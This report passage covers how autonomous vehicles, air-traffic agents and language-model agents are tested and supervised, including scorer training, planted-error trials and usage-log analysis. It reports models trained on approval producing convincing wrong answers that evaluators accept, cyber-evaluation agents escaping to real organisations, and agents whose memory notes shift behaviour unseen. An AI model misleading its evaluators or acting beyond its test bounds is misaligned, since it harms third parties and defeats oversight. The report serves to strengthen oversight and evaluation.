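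To find the events that operators missed, reviewers have to search the rest of the recording. A program can flag hard braking, narrow gaps and objects whose classification keeps changing, as Herzberg's did. Reviewers should also watch a random sample of the driving that the program didn't flag, to estimate how many dangerous events it misses. AVSC's separate review team would not be enough by itself, because it examines new events that crews have flagged and would therefore miss those that a lax operator failed to notice.

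Replay requires assumptions about how other people would have behaved. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated how its standard emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo, which had an interest in the result, assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The NTSB gave the finding more weight because others had also tested the braking. Thatcham Research in Britain, for example, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

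If the sensors missed a pedestrian, the simulated road will be empty and a necessary intervention will look needless, so engineers also have to watch the video. Video can also mislead. Herzberg becomes visible in the Tempe footage only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much better than the footage suggests. A reviewer with only the video might have concluded that the operator had almost no chance of avoiding her.

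The reviewers should not work for the team that wrote the software or know which operator or version they are judging. At least two should classify each event separately, before they see how the operator described it. Uber had its operators label takeovers on a tablet as "Critical" if the situation was potentially hazardous or "Autonomy" if it was not. An operator's misunderstanding can therefore affect the record twice, when she decides whether to take over and when she chooses the label. Comparing each operator's labels with the reviewers' decisions would show what she has misunderstood, so the company could teach the cautious operator about buses and the lax one about cyclists.

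Reviewers should not judge an intervention by its outcome. In an earlier incident, one of Uber's operators took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle in her lane but hit a parked car. The collision does not show that she should have left the automation in charge.

Even a perfectly corrected count of interventions may be too small to support a conclusion. For five needed interventions in 10,000 km, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.16 to 1.2 per 1,000 km. To show that a new version is better, a company needs far more driving than this, and it should spread its operators evenly across both versions.

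The same problem will arise when operators move from the vehicle to a control room. Someone supervising several vehicles is likely to log mostly the problems that the vehicles report, so the number of recorded problems could fall because nobody is on board to notice the others. To find out whether the software has improved, the company would have to search the full recordings from before and after the move in the same way.

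## Training the evaluators who design, run and score tests

Reviewers who search full recordings will find dangerous events only if they can recognise them. Planning and running a test also take knowledge, and an evaluator of an autonomous system needs to understand the field where people will use it, the technology, test design and human factors.

When testing an insulin pump that sets its own doses, an evaluator who knows little about diabetes might accept a blood-sugar level that leaves a patient too confused to respond to an alarm. If she doesn't understand learned software, she might assume that a pump that handles exercise and fever separately will handle both together. If she knows too little about test design, she might treat 15 error-free patients as proof that the pump is safe. And if she doesn't know human factors, she might explain the alarms to patients during the test, then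 record that patients understand them.

Few people know all four subjects well, so most evaluations need a team. Team members still have to learn some of each other's subjects. A diabetes nurse may know that patients sleep through an insulin pump's quiet alarms but not think to mention it, and a programmer who has never watched a patient use a pump won't ask.

### What the Pentagon says its testers lack

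The US Department of Defense devotes a chapter of its September 2025 guidebook to personnel. Some of the department's testers have experience with testing but not autonomy. Its autonomy specialists, especially those from software and AI, often don't know how military testing works. People from other specialties may know neither subject, yet they have to support the tests or use the results. The chapter then lists the errors each role is prone to.

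| Role | Error | Invented example for a delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Misunderstand the factors, measures and scenarios of autonomy | Fly the same clear route 200 times |
| Software and AI developers | Misinterpret what military testing needs | Report average accuracy and leave out the failed cases |
| Programme managers | Misallocate test resources | Spend the whole budget on flights and leave nothing for trials with operators |
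| System developers and engineers | Design systems that are hard to test | Keep no record of why the drone changed course |
| Commanders and operators | Misapply autonomy in their plans | Send the drone into fog because it passed its tests in sunshine |

The Department expects these errors to make tests longer and more expensive, leave design faults undetected, and shift the risk to the system's eventual users. It describes the problem as one of education, training and the make-up of the workforce, but the 11 methods it recommends are all ways of building or testing systems, such as simulation and continuous testing, and none is a course for testers.

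One of the 11, *task-based certification*, builds on what testers already know. Testers certify the machine for one task at a time, much as the armed forces qualify a person. The Department acknowledges that judging a complex task this way is partly subjective.

FedScoop's *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation* reports a call for AI specialists to learn how the military tests and for testers to learn how neural networks reach decisions.

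### Courses for testers

The *Test and Evaluation Workforce Report* (2025), from the Pentagon's Office of Systems Engineering and Architecture, counts nearly 10,000 people in the test workforce, about 80% of them civilians. Members of this workforce have three years from the start of a job to earn a foundational certificate, or five to earn a practitioner's certificate. The foundational courses take 40 hours and the practitioner courses another 133. The courses cover how the Pentagon buys equipment, systems engineering, and how to plan, run and report a test. None of the eight course descriptions mentions autonomy, AI or human factors.

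Specialised training consists of individual courses and *credentials*, which combine at least two courses with a final project or assessment. In July 2025, one credential on statistical test methods was complete and 16 others were in preparation. Several were available by February 2026, according to the office's *Technical Workforce Highlight* (2026). T&E Enterprise's *T&E Training* lists an introductory course on testing autonomous systems, and Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) describes an online course on how AI affects test planning. The office announced another course in *AI-Enabled Capabilities Requiring T&E* (2025).

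Military test pilots get much more practical teaching. The US Air Force Test Pilot School runs a year-long course that now includes five weeks on AI and data-driven testing. *A New Era in Testing* (Cloys) describes the first two-week block, held with Stanford University in January 2025. In the first week, students learned how robots perceive their surroundings and make decisions, and wrote code for robots to compare learned behaviour with traditional control methods. They spent the second week visiting companies, including the chip maker NVIDIA and the drone maker Skydio. An Air Force officer told Stanford University (2025) that the aim was for test pilots and engineers to be able to apply data-driven techniques in their work.

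The school held a similar two-week workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that August. Students programmed and tested a small self-driving race car and used machine learning to look for anomalies in flight tests. The school plans to alternate between MIT in summer and Stanford in winter (Epperly and Rodriguez, 2025, *Air Force Test Pilot School Collaborates with DAF-MIT AI Accelerator*). Students also get some exposure to human factors. In 2024 one class evaluated helmet tracking and large touchscreens during flights in two modified L-29 jets (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner*). Under the school's partnership with the Operator Performance Laboratory, instructors complete a doctorate before they return to teach.

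For a final project in 2025, students helped the manufacturer Lockheed Martin build AI agents that fly an aircraft away from incoming missiles. Aerospace America reports that the team trained dozens of agents in simplified, randomised simulations and moved the best ones to more realistic simulators. Students watched the agents' manoeuvres from a simulated cockpit before flying with them. The team then tested at least five agents in a modified F-16 on about six flights against simulated missiles. The pilots selected an agent on a tablet and took back control when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

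This is probably the best training described here, because students had to predict what a learned system would do and then see whether it did. It is weaker as an evaluation, because the participants who told Aerospace America that the agents had successfully moved from simulation to real flight had worked on the project themselves. US nuclear regulators, by contrast, expect people who had no part in a control room's design to run its final test.

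Civilian testers can take university courses. The University of Maryland's *Autonomy and AI Fundamentals* (2026) is a three-credit graduate course on evaluating autonomous aviation systems. Students practise proving properties of software mathematically, train systems that learn by trial and error, and program machine perception. The course description does not mention the people who will supervise the aircraft.

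None of these organisations has published evidence that its graduates design better tests. The Pentagon's office looks at how many students complete a certification course, how they rate it, whether it is relevant to their jobs, and whether they would recommend it. A tester could complete the course, rate it highly and still design a poor test, such as flying the drone 200 times along one clear route.

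A school could check the course directly by giving students test plans with ten planted flaws each, such as participants who helped design the system or a pass mark chosen after the results came in. Each student would review one plan before the course and a different one after it, and half the class would get the plans in the opposite order. The school should also count objections to sound parts of the plans, since a student could find every flaw by criticising everything.

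Training also does little good if organisations assign people to subjects they don't know. The Pentagon's operational test office oversaw 173 weapon programmes in 2025, when the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut its staff. Officials there told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they now had more programmes to oversee, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings (GAO, *Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026).

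### Examining software as a trainee air traffic controller

Evaluators who lack a good standard for a machine can sometimes borrow one that experts already use for people. For *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the first course that trainee controllers take at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. The human course lasts five months, follows UK regulations, and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional airspace. Instructors grade trainees on safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring airspace, communication, and human factors such as resilience after mistakes.

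Over a year, the researchers held 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors to decide which parts of the course a machine could take. They kept the first four areas, although they fixed the agreements with neighbouring airspace in advance. They left out communication and human factors because the agents sent instructions through a software interface rather than by radio. Developers could use the practice exercises freely, but the researchers held back the examination exercises, as the college does with trainees.

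For each examination, an instructor watched three half-hour runs, graded each area on a four-point scale and wrote down the evidence for each grade. A certified assessor then read the three reports together and decided whether each area was satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. Candidates rarely fail for an isolated small error, but they may fail for a repeated flaw in technique.

The researchers tested two prototypes. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for the most efficient flight paths that meet its constraints.

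| Agent and date | Areas judged satisfactory | Areas judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

A candidate has to be satisfactory in every area, so neither agent passed. The safety grades show why the instructors' knowledge mattered. Aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and the assessors reported no violations of this rule for either agent. A program that only counted violations would have given both full marks for safety. But controllers learn to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the weather changes, a pilot responds late or the controller can give no further instructions. In Hawk's runs, the assessor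 noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

The written evidence also helped developers. In January the assessor noted that Hawk's plans were short-term and missed the bigger picture. The developers changed Hawk to identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner, and its planning grade rose. Some of that improvement may be specific to the examination. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exercises, so Hawk seems to have taken the same ones twice, the second time after its developers had read detailed reports on its mistakes. A third examination with new exercises would show how much of the improvement carries over.

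### Where a human standard may not fit

Instructors may mark a machine down just for doing things differently. Falcon scored lower than Hawk on controlling, partly because it tended to use highly optimised paths rather than the orderly, repeatable techniques that trainees learn. The test pilots saw similarly unfamiliar behaviour from their missile-evading agents. One agent banked right and pushed the nose over to turn left, which lifted the crew out of their seats.

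An unfamiliar technique can be sound and still have drawbacks that the result doesn't show. If a human controller has to take over from Falcon, she needs to understand its plan quickly, and a standard technique makes that easier. Evaluators could therefore grade a plan's margin for error separately from how easily a colleague could follow it. Ensuring separation between aircraft would count toward the first grade for any controller, human or machine. Using the taught technique would count mostly toward the second, and might not matter at all in airspace with no human controllers.

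A human examination also relies on abilities that it doesn't test. Instructors have watched a trainee for months before she takes it, and they can assume that someone who handles three difficult exercises will also handle slightly different ones. A machine may not, because its abilities need not be correlated in the way a person's are. Ninety minutes of observation is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a trainee. Software can partly make up for this by running thousands of exercises. A program could pick out the runs with the narrowest margins and send them to instructors, along with a random sample of the rest.

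Even a pass would have covered only part of the job, because the course is the first stage of a controller's training. Carvell and colleagues call their method human-in-the-loop because people judge the agents, but no controller worked alongside either agent. The results therefore can't show whether a controller would notice Hawk's unsafe instruction in time to cancel it.

### Getting scorers to agree

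To test whether a grade depends on which instructor gives it, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors grade each run independently. They compared the instructors' rankings using Spearman's rho, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average between pairs of instructors was 0.59, far above chance, and instructors were about as consistent on agents as on people. Carvell and colleagues call this agreement strong, but "moderate" seems fairer.

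Using more scorers would help. If their errors are independent, the correlation between the average grades of two panels of *k* scorers is about

*k* × 0.59 ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.59)

This gives 0.81 for panels of three and 0.91 for panels of seven. But in an agent's examination, one instructor observed, and an assessor then worked from the written reports.

Training can also make individual scorers more consistent. It usually begins with a written guide and *shared examples*, which are runs that experts have already scored and explained. The most useful examples are borderline cases that scorers may disagree about, such as passing a cyclist at a distance of 1.2 metres, rather than obvious failures such as hitting one.

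Trainees then score practice runs alone before comparing results and explaining their disagreements. One may have called a pass 1.2 metres from a cyclist safe because nobody got hurt, while another called it unsafe because the cyclist had no room to swerve. The evaluator decides which reason fits the purpose of the test and adds a rule to the guide. If she lets the scorers settle on a middle score instead, they will disagree again about similar passes.

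Research on how managers rate employees supports teaching a shared standard. In a 1994 review, David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt found that this approach, called *frame-of-reference training*, improved the accuracy of ratings more than the other kinds they compared. By contrast, John Bernardin and Earl Pence reported in 1980 that teaching raters to avoid two typical errors, being too lenient and giving one person similar marks for everything, reduced these patterns but made the ratings less accurate. Similarly, telling scorers that they find too few unsafe runs may lead them to mark more runs as unsafe without improving their judgement.

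To find out whether the practice has worked, she needs a measure that allows for agreement by luck. Suppose two scorers judge 100 runs.

| | B says unsafe | B says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says unsafe | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| A says safe | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 80 runs, which sounds good. But each calls 25% of runs unsafe, so if they scored at random at those rates, they would both say "unsafe" 6.25% of the time (0.25 × 0.25) and both say "safe" 56.25% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). They would agree on 62.5% of runs by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, shows how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

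kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.80 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If B had called every run safe without watching any, he would still have agreed with A 75% of the time, but kappa would have been 0.

The disagreement greatly affects the test result. Either scorer alone would report that 25% of runs were unsafe. The figure falls to 15% if the evaluator counts only the runs that both scorers call unsafe, and rises to 35% if she counts every run that either calls unsafe. She should choose the rule before scoring begins, or have a third person who hasn't seen the earlier scores judge the 20 disputed runs.

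Kappa has limits of its own. With 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval around 0.47 is about 0.26 to 0.68. Kappa also depends on how common unsafe runs are. If both scorers had called the same 40 runs unsafe and another 40 safe, and each alone had again called 10 of the rest unsafe, they would still have agreed on 80%, but kappa would have been 0.60. Comparing kappas from tests with different failure rates is therefore risky. Two scorers with the same misunderstanding can also have a kappa of 1, so the evaluator should compare their scores with an expert's as well.

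Over weeks of work, scorers can start to disagree with each other again, or can all depart from the guide in the same way. To catch this, the evaluator can mix runs with known scores into the ordinary work, perhaps one in every 20, without saying which they are. If scorers start to disagree with the known scores, they need more practice, and somebody has to rescore the runs since the last good check. Earlier runs also need rescoring when a rule is added to the guide partway through, because scorers judged them by a different standard.

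### Scoring language models

Scorers who have practised and agree with each other can still be misled by output that seems right. Developers train many language models partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. In a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, participants had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer to a reading question, or a piece of code, was correct. Training the model on people's preferences did not make it better at these tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that participants accepted by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the code.

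The models are now old and the participants had little time, so these figures are weak evidence of how often experts misjudge current models. The problem can still arise wherever developers reward models for gaining approval, because a convincing wrong answer earns the same reward as a correct one. Evaluators can reduce it by giving scorers more time and ways to check answers that don't depend on how they read, such as running the code.

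Experts can also write scoring criteria for a program to apply. For HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors wrote criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations, and a language model scores the answers against them. This makes it practical to score far more answers than doctors could read. Doctors still need to score a sample by hand so that the evaluator can compare their judgements with the model's.

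In *assisted review*, an AI helps a person to score. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2024 that people reviewing code with an AI critic wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the AI did by itself. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, is more worried about automation bias among expert reviewers, particularly at nuclear regulators. He argues that an aid that is right 95% of the time does the most harm after reviewers have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. As evidence that experts are vulnerable, he cites a finding that a biased AI that explained its advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, much more than accurate AI raised it.

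Nuclear reviews take months or years, and several people check the same documents. Stein thinks this offers protection, but that a long run of reliable AI output can also make a whole team careless. He recommends that reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's, trace each of its claims to evidence, and regularly work without it. He also wants organisations to show the AI's limits at the start, keep named people accountable and monitor how reviewers behave over time. The proposals are sensible, but he presents no trial of them. A reviewer who follows the first one and reads everything before consulting the AI saves little time.

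Scoring a random sample takes less work. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 300 as unsafe, and human scorers confirm 240 of them. The scorers also read a random 300 of the 9,700 unflagged transcripts, without knowing which group any transcript came from, and find 3 unsafe ones. That 1% rate suggests about 97 unsafe transcripts among the 9,700, so the AI would have missed roughly 97 of 337 unsafe transcripts, or 29%. The estimate is rough, since 3 out of 300 is compatible with anything from about 20 to 280 missed transcripts, but checking only the flagged transcripts would have given no estimate of how many the AI missed.

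### Keeping a test away from real targets

Evaluators can also cause harm by setting up a test incorrectly. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations had let its models reach real organisations. In such a test, the agent is supposed to attack only practice targets on a closed network. If the network has a route out, the agent can do real damage while following its instructions.

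People who set up these tests therefore need to understand networks as well as AI, and they should check the isolation themselves instead of trusting a diagram. Before a run, someone can try to connect from inside the test environment to an outside server that the team owns. If the connection succeeds, the run should not start. A second person should repeat the check after every change to the software or the network. Evaluators also need to take care when they invent company names, because a made-up internet address may belong to somebody. They can use domain names that internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them.

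Evaluators still need to isolate the test environment when they instruct an agent to attack only fictional targets. An agent told that everything it can reach is part of the exercise has a reason to treat a real company as fictional. Someone with the authority and means to cut the connection also has to watch the outgoing traffic during the run. This person does the job of a safety operator during the test, although supervising software agents in ordinary use raises further problems.

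Evaluators can practise checking that a test network is isolated, much as operators practise handling failures. An instructor could secretly open a route from the test network to a harmless server, then ask a trainee to prepare a run. If she starts the agent without finding the route, the instructor can show her which check would have revealed it.

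## Supervising software agents built on language models

A language-model agent is a program in which the model chooses the next action and carries it out with tools, such as a web browser or a company's database. In ordinary use, the operator is usually whoever typed the request. That person may be a programmer, an accountant or someone planning a day out, and has probably never trained as a supervisor.

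### What the operator does

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. If someone asks it to buy museum tickets, her work as operator has five parts:

1. Set the task and the permissions. She names the museums and the day, and decides what the agent may open, change or spend. She can also edit its plan, for example to make it use the museums' own websites.
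2. Approve actions. The agent stops for her consent before it does something irreversible, such as paying.
3. Watch progress. The screen lists the agent's steps beside a live view of the browser.
4. Interrupt. She can stop the agent, or take over the browser if it cannot find the booking page.
5. Check the result. She makes sure that the tickets are for the right day and that the museum is open.

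Much of the work of supervising an agent comes before it starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers watched the agents and reviewed their code, but they also configured the agents in advance and planned the work with them. They found the finished code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

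The practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched agents more or less closely depending on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Several did not always read the reasoning that agents display, because it was too long or took too much attention. These findings are self-reports, so they do not show how many errors operators catch.

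### How the operator loses track

Suppose an office manager supervises an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders and drafts payments. At first it handles one invoice at a time in four steps. She sees every step and has a good mental model of the agent.

Suppose an operator has an agent process a month's invoices in 100 steps, each using the results of earlier ones. If the agent reads dollars as pounds at step 3, it can do everything else correctly and still get the total wrong, and she will see nothing odd if she checks at step 80. Even if each step independently had a 99% chance of being right, the run would have only a 37% chance of containing no error, unless the agent corrected itself. The same request may also produce different steps next month, which makes it hard for her to learn what a normal run looks like.

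The agent keeps notes between runs. After its operator approves several invoices without order numbers from one supplier, it may note that this supplier does not need them. The note changes the agent's behavior without a software update, so the operator has no reason to revise her beliefs about it. A colleague who takes over from her inherits notes that mix facts with the agent's guesses.

Next, the firm connects the agent to its bank. Until then, a wrong match produced a wrong draft, which the manager could correct at any time before Friday's payments. Now a wrong match can lead to a wrong payment within seconds. The manager may still understand how the agent reads invoices, but she is wrong about how long she has to stop a mistake.

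When an agent delegates work to ten others and combines their reports into a summary, one agent's guess may look like an established fact by the time the operator reads it. If each of the ten acts every five seconds, together they take 120 actions a minute. An operator who needs ten seconds to judge an action can check six of those, or 5%.

The operator now needs longer to work out what is happening and has less time before the harm is done. If a payment is sent 30 seconds after a wrong match and she needs two minutes to read the log, she cannot prevent the payment by watching. Her only real chance of stopping it is to approve payments before they are sent.

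### The assumption that a person can supervise

Armed forces are buying agents for command and control that might track nearby ships or propose how to move units. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (August 2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues examined whether existing test methods suit such agents. They reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO. They identified what each practice assumes about the system under test and found eight assumptions in total.

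| Assumption | What testers take for granted |
|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can divide what the system might do into classes and sample from each |
| Specifiable inputs | They know in advance what information the system will receive |
| Fixed connections | The tools and services it uses stay the same after testing |
| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process |
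| Current evidence | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change to the system |
| Stable objective | The system pursues the same goal throughout |
| Composability | The behaviour of separately tested parts is a reliable guide to the whole |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to prevent unacceptable behaviour |

Richard and colleagues conclude that agents weaken all eight. For the first seven, they set out ten narrower claims that testers could try to support, and they assess methods for each. They do not assess the eighth, supervisability, because their collection did not include methods for studies with people. Such studies are needed because supervisability is a property of the operator and the system together. They also argue that nobody can judge an operator's reliance on a system without a stable baseline for the system's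 behaviour. For example, if an agent's error rate may have tripled since its last test, nobody can say whether checking one action in ten is enough.

First-failure trials and signal detection measures already exist, so the missing methods are a limit of this review rather than of the field. The missing baseline is a harder problem, but it does not justify delaying evaluation. Evaluators can freeze one version of an agent, including its memory and tools, plant failures in it, and count how many of them the operators catch. The result would no longer apply once the agent had changed enough, but the same is true of tests of the agent alone.

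Richard and colleagues call supervisability the largest gap. They write that until there are criteria for it, promises of human oversight rest on an operator's presence rather than on evidence that she exercises any oversight. They inferred the problems from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, without running trials, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may have gone further.

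They also warn that approval rates are ambiguous, because operators approve more often both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes a habit. The same ambiguity affects data on how people use agents outside the armed forces.

### What usage logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest public source on approvals and interruptions. It draws partly on data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users had to approve each of the agent's actions by default, but they could switch to automatic approval. They could also interrupt a *turn*, the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

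| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets the logs to mean that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the logs cannot show that supervision improved. A user who approves each action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, so she has less need to interrupt. Suppose that over 100 turns, a new user refuses six harmful actions and interrupts two more, while an experienced user with automatic approval interrupts four. The experienced user interrupts twice as often but stops only four harmful actions, compared with the new user's eight.

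Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start. Many interruptions are not made to correct errors. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone.

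Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Yet the company takes a rising intervention rate among its customers as a sign of active monitoring. Good supervision could accompany either a rise or a fall in interventions, so the count is not a measure of supervision. The data also omit the errors that users missed, as a safety operator's log does.

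To protect privacy, Anthropic had Claude classify the sessions, so Claude's mistakes carry over into the figures. In spring 2026, the company let three outside research groups study its usage data in a similar way. Anthropic reports that the categories depended on how the researchers worded their questions, and that errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations.

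Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed. This gap could arise even if users review both carefully, because most actions are probably safe and a user who rejects a plan may just prefer a different one. To find out whether users notice dangerous actions, testers have to insert some among the requests.

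### Planted errors

Anthropic studied how 1,053 paid professional testers handled permission requests during coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused permission. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

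This is close to a first-failure design, with far more participants than most. However, Anthropic published the result to support a product change that removes most of these requests, so it had an interest in finding that people review them badly. The testers were also not working on their own code and had little to lose. The company does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the people who had answered 50 requests before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

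An operator who reviews finished work has more time but can still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a defect that the checks missed in the other two. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

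In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the silent defect made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in the 71 usable tasks with silent defects.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
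| Checked a risk connected with the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total fixed to 28 of 71. Nearly everyone checked something, so an evaluator would have learned almost nothing by asking operators whether they had checked. In five tasks, the participant produced evidence that revealed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

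Participants also usually did not realize when they had missed a defect. For 34 of the 43 missed defects (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those in which they fixed it, though some of that difference is the time it takes to fix a defect.

A better display may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of 12 people each. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In the second, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

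The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display (0.85). The study had only 12 participants, so all three figures are rough.

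Supervision helps with some tasks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. But they concentrated on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent did what it did.

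*The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* (Qasemzadeh, 2026), a master's project, tested three versions of an exam registration website with 160 people. Participants intervened less often when the system suggested or made the choices than when they registered by hand. This is weak evidence about supervision, because the interventions counted in the manual version included the ordinary edits people make when filling in a form.

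### Which older findings carry over

The clearest parallel with older research is that knowing about a limitation does not make people act on it. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study knew the checks were incomplete, much as drivers in Victor and colleagues' study knew their car's limits. Experience with agents did not help participants find defects either, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This fits earlier evidence that operators need to understand the particular task, and that general familiarity with AI is a poor substitute.

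Feedback on missed errors may also help, as it seemed to in the spacecraft simulations. Participants completed two rounds of three tasks and, between rounds, saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, but no more frequent. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

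Operators probably also become complacent after a software agent has run reliably, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers is consistent with complacency. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. They suggest that the failure briefly made people more careful. If so, the fix rate after a correct task should have returned to its usual level, which was about 39% among participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure. Instead it was 9%. Only six people had a correct task in between, so chance or the particular tasks probably explain part of the drop.

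None of these experiments followed people through weeks of reliable operation, when complacency should be worst. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to another Anthropic analysis, so a two-hour experiment covers a tenth of an average week's use.

Research on how quickly drivers take over applies less often to software agents, because a driver has seconds to respond, whereas a developer can often review code before anyone uses it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of its agents' actions are irreversible, though these may include the most harmful ones. Most participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to do other work while the agent ran and come back later. When they returned, they would be less like drivers watching a road than like Bainbridge's operators starting a shift, who needed time to find out what the plant was doing.

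It remains unclear whether the trade-off that Onnasch and colleagues found, in which more automation improves normal performance but worsens recovery from failure, applies to agents. An evaluator could test this by randomly assigning people either to approve each action or to let the agent run and interrupt it when needed, and planting the same failures in both groups. The evaluator could also vary the number of agents per person. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study supervised three tasks at once, but nobody supervised the same tasks one at a time for comparison.

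There is even less evidence on whether programmers lose skills by relying on agents. One of 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment reported getting rusty at coding because the agent wrote everything. If that is common, today's figures for experienced programmers may overstate how well the same people will review code in a few years.

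## Judging whether human oversight is adequate

Most rules on human oversight require organisations to appoint or train somebody, but few require them to check whether that person can catch a failure. A company can therefore have a training certificate for every operator without any evidence that any of them would stop the machine in time.

### What the rules ask for

| Rule | Duty to appoint or train | Duty to show that the person can do the job | Status in October 2026 |
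|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Support the AI literacy of staff | None | Applies, in a softer form since July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority | Implied, with no method given | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Certify that operators have had training | Yes, but only for weapons that need senior review | In effect since January 2023 |
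| Political Declaration on military AI | Train people who use or approve military AI | None | Not legally binding |
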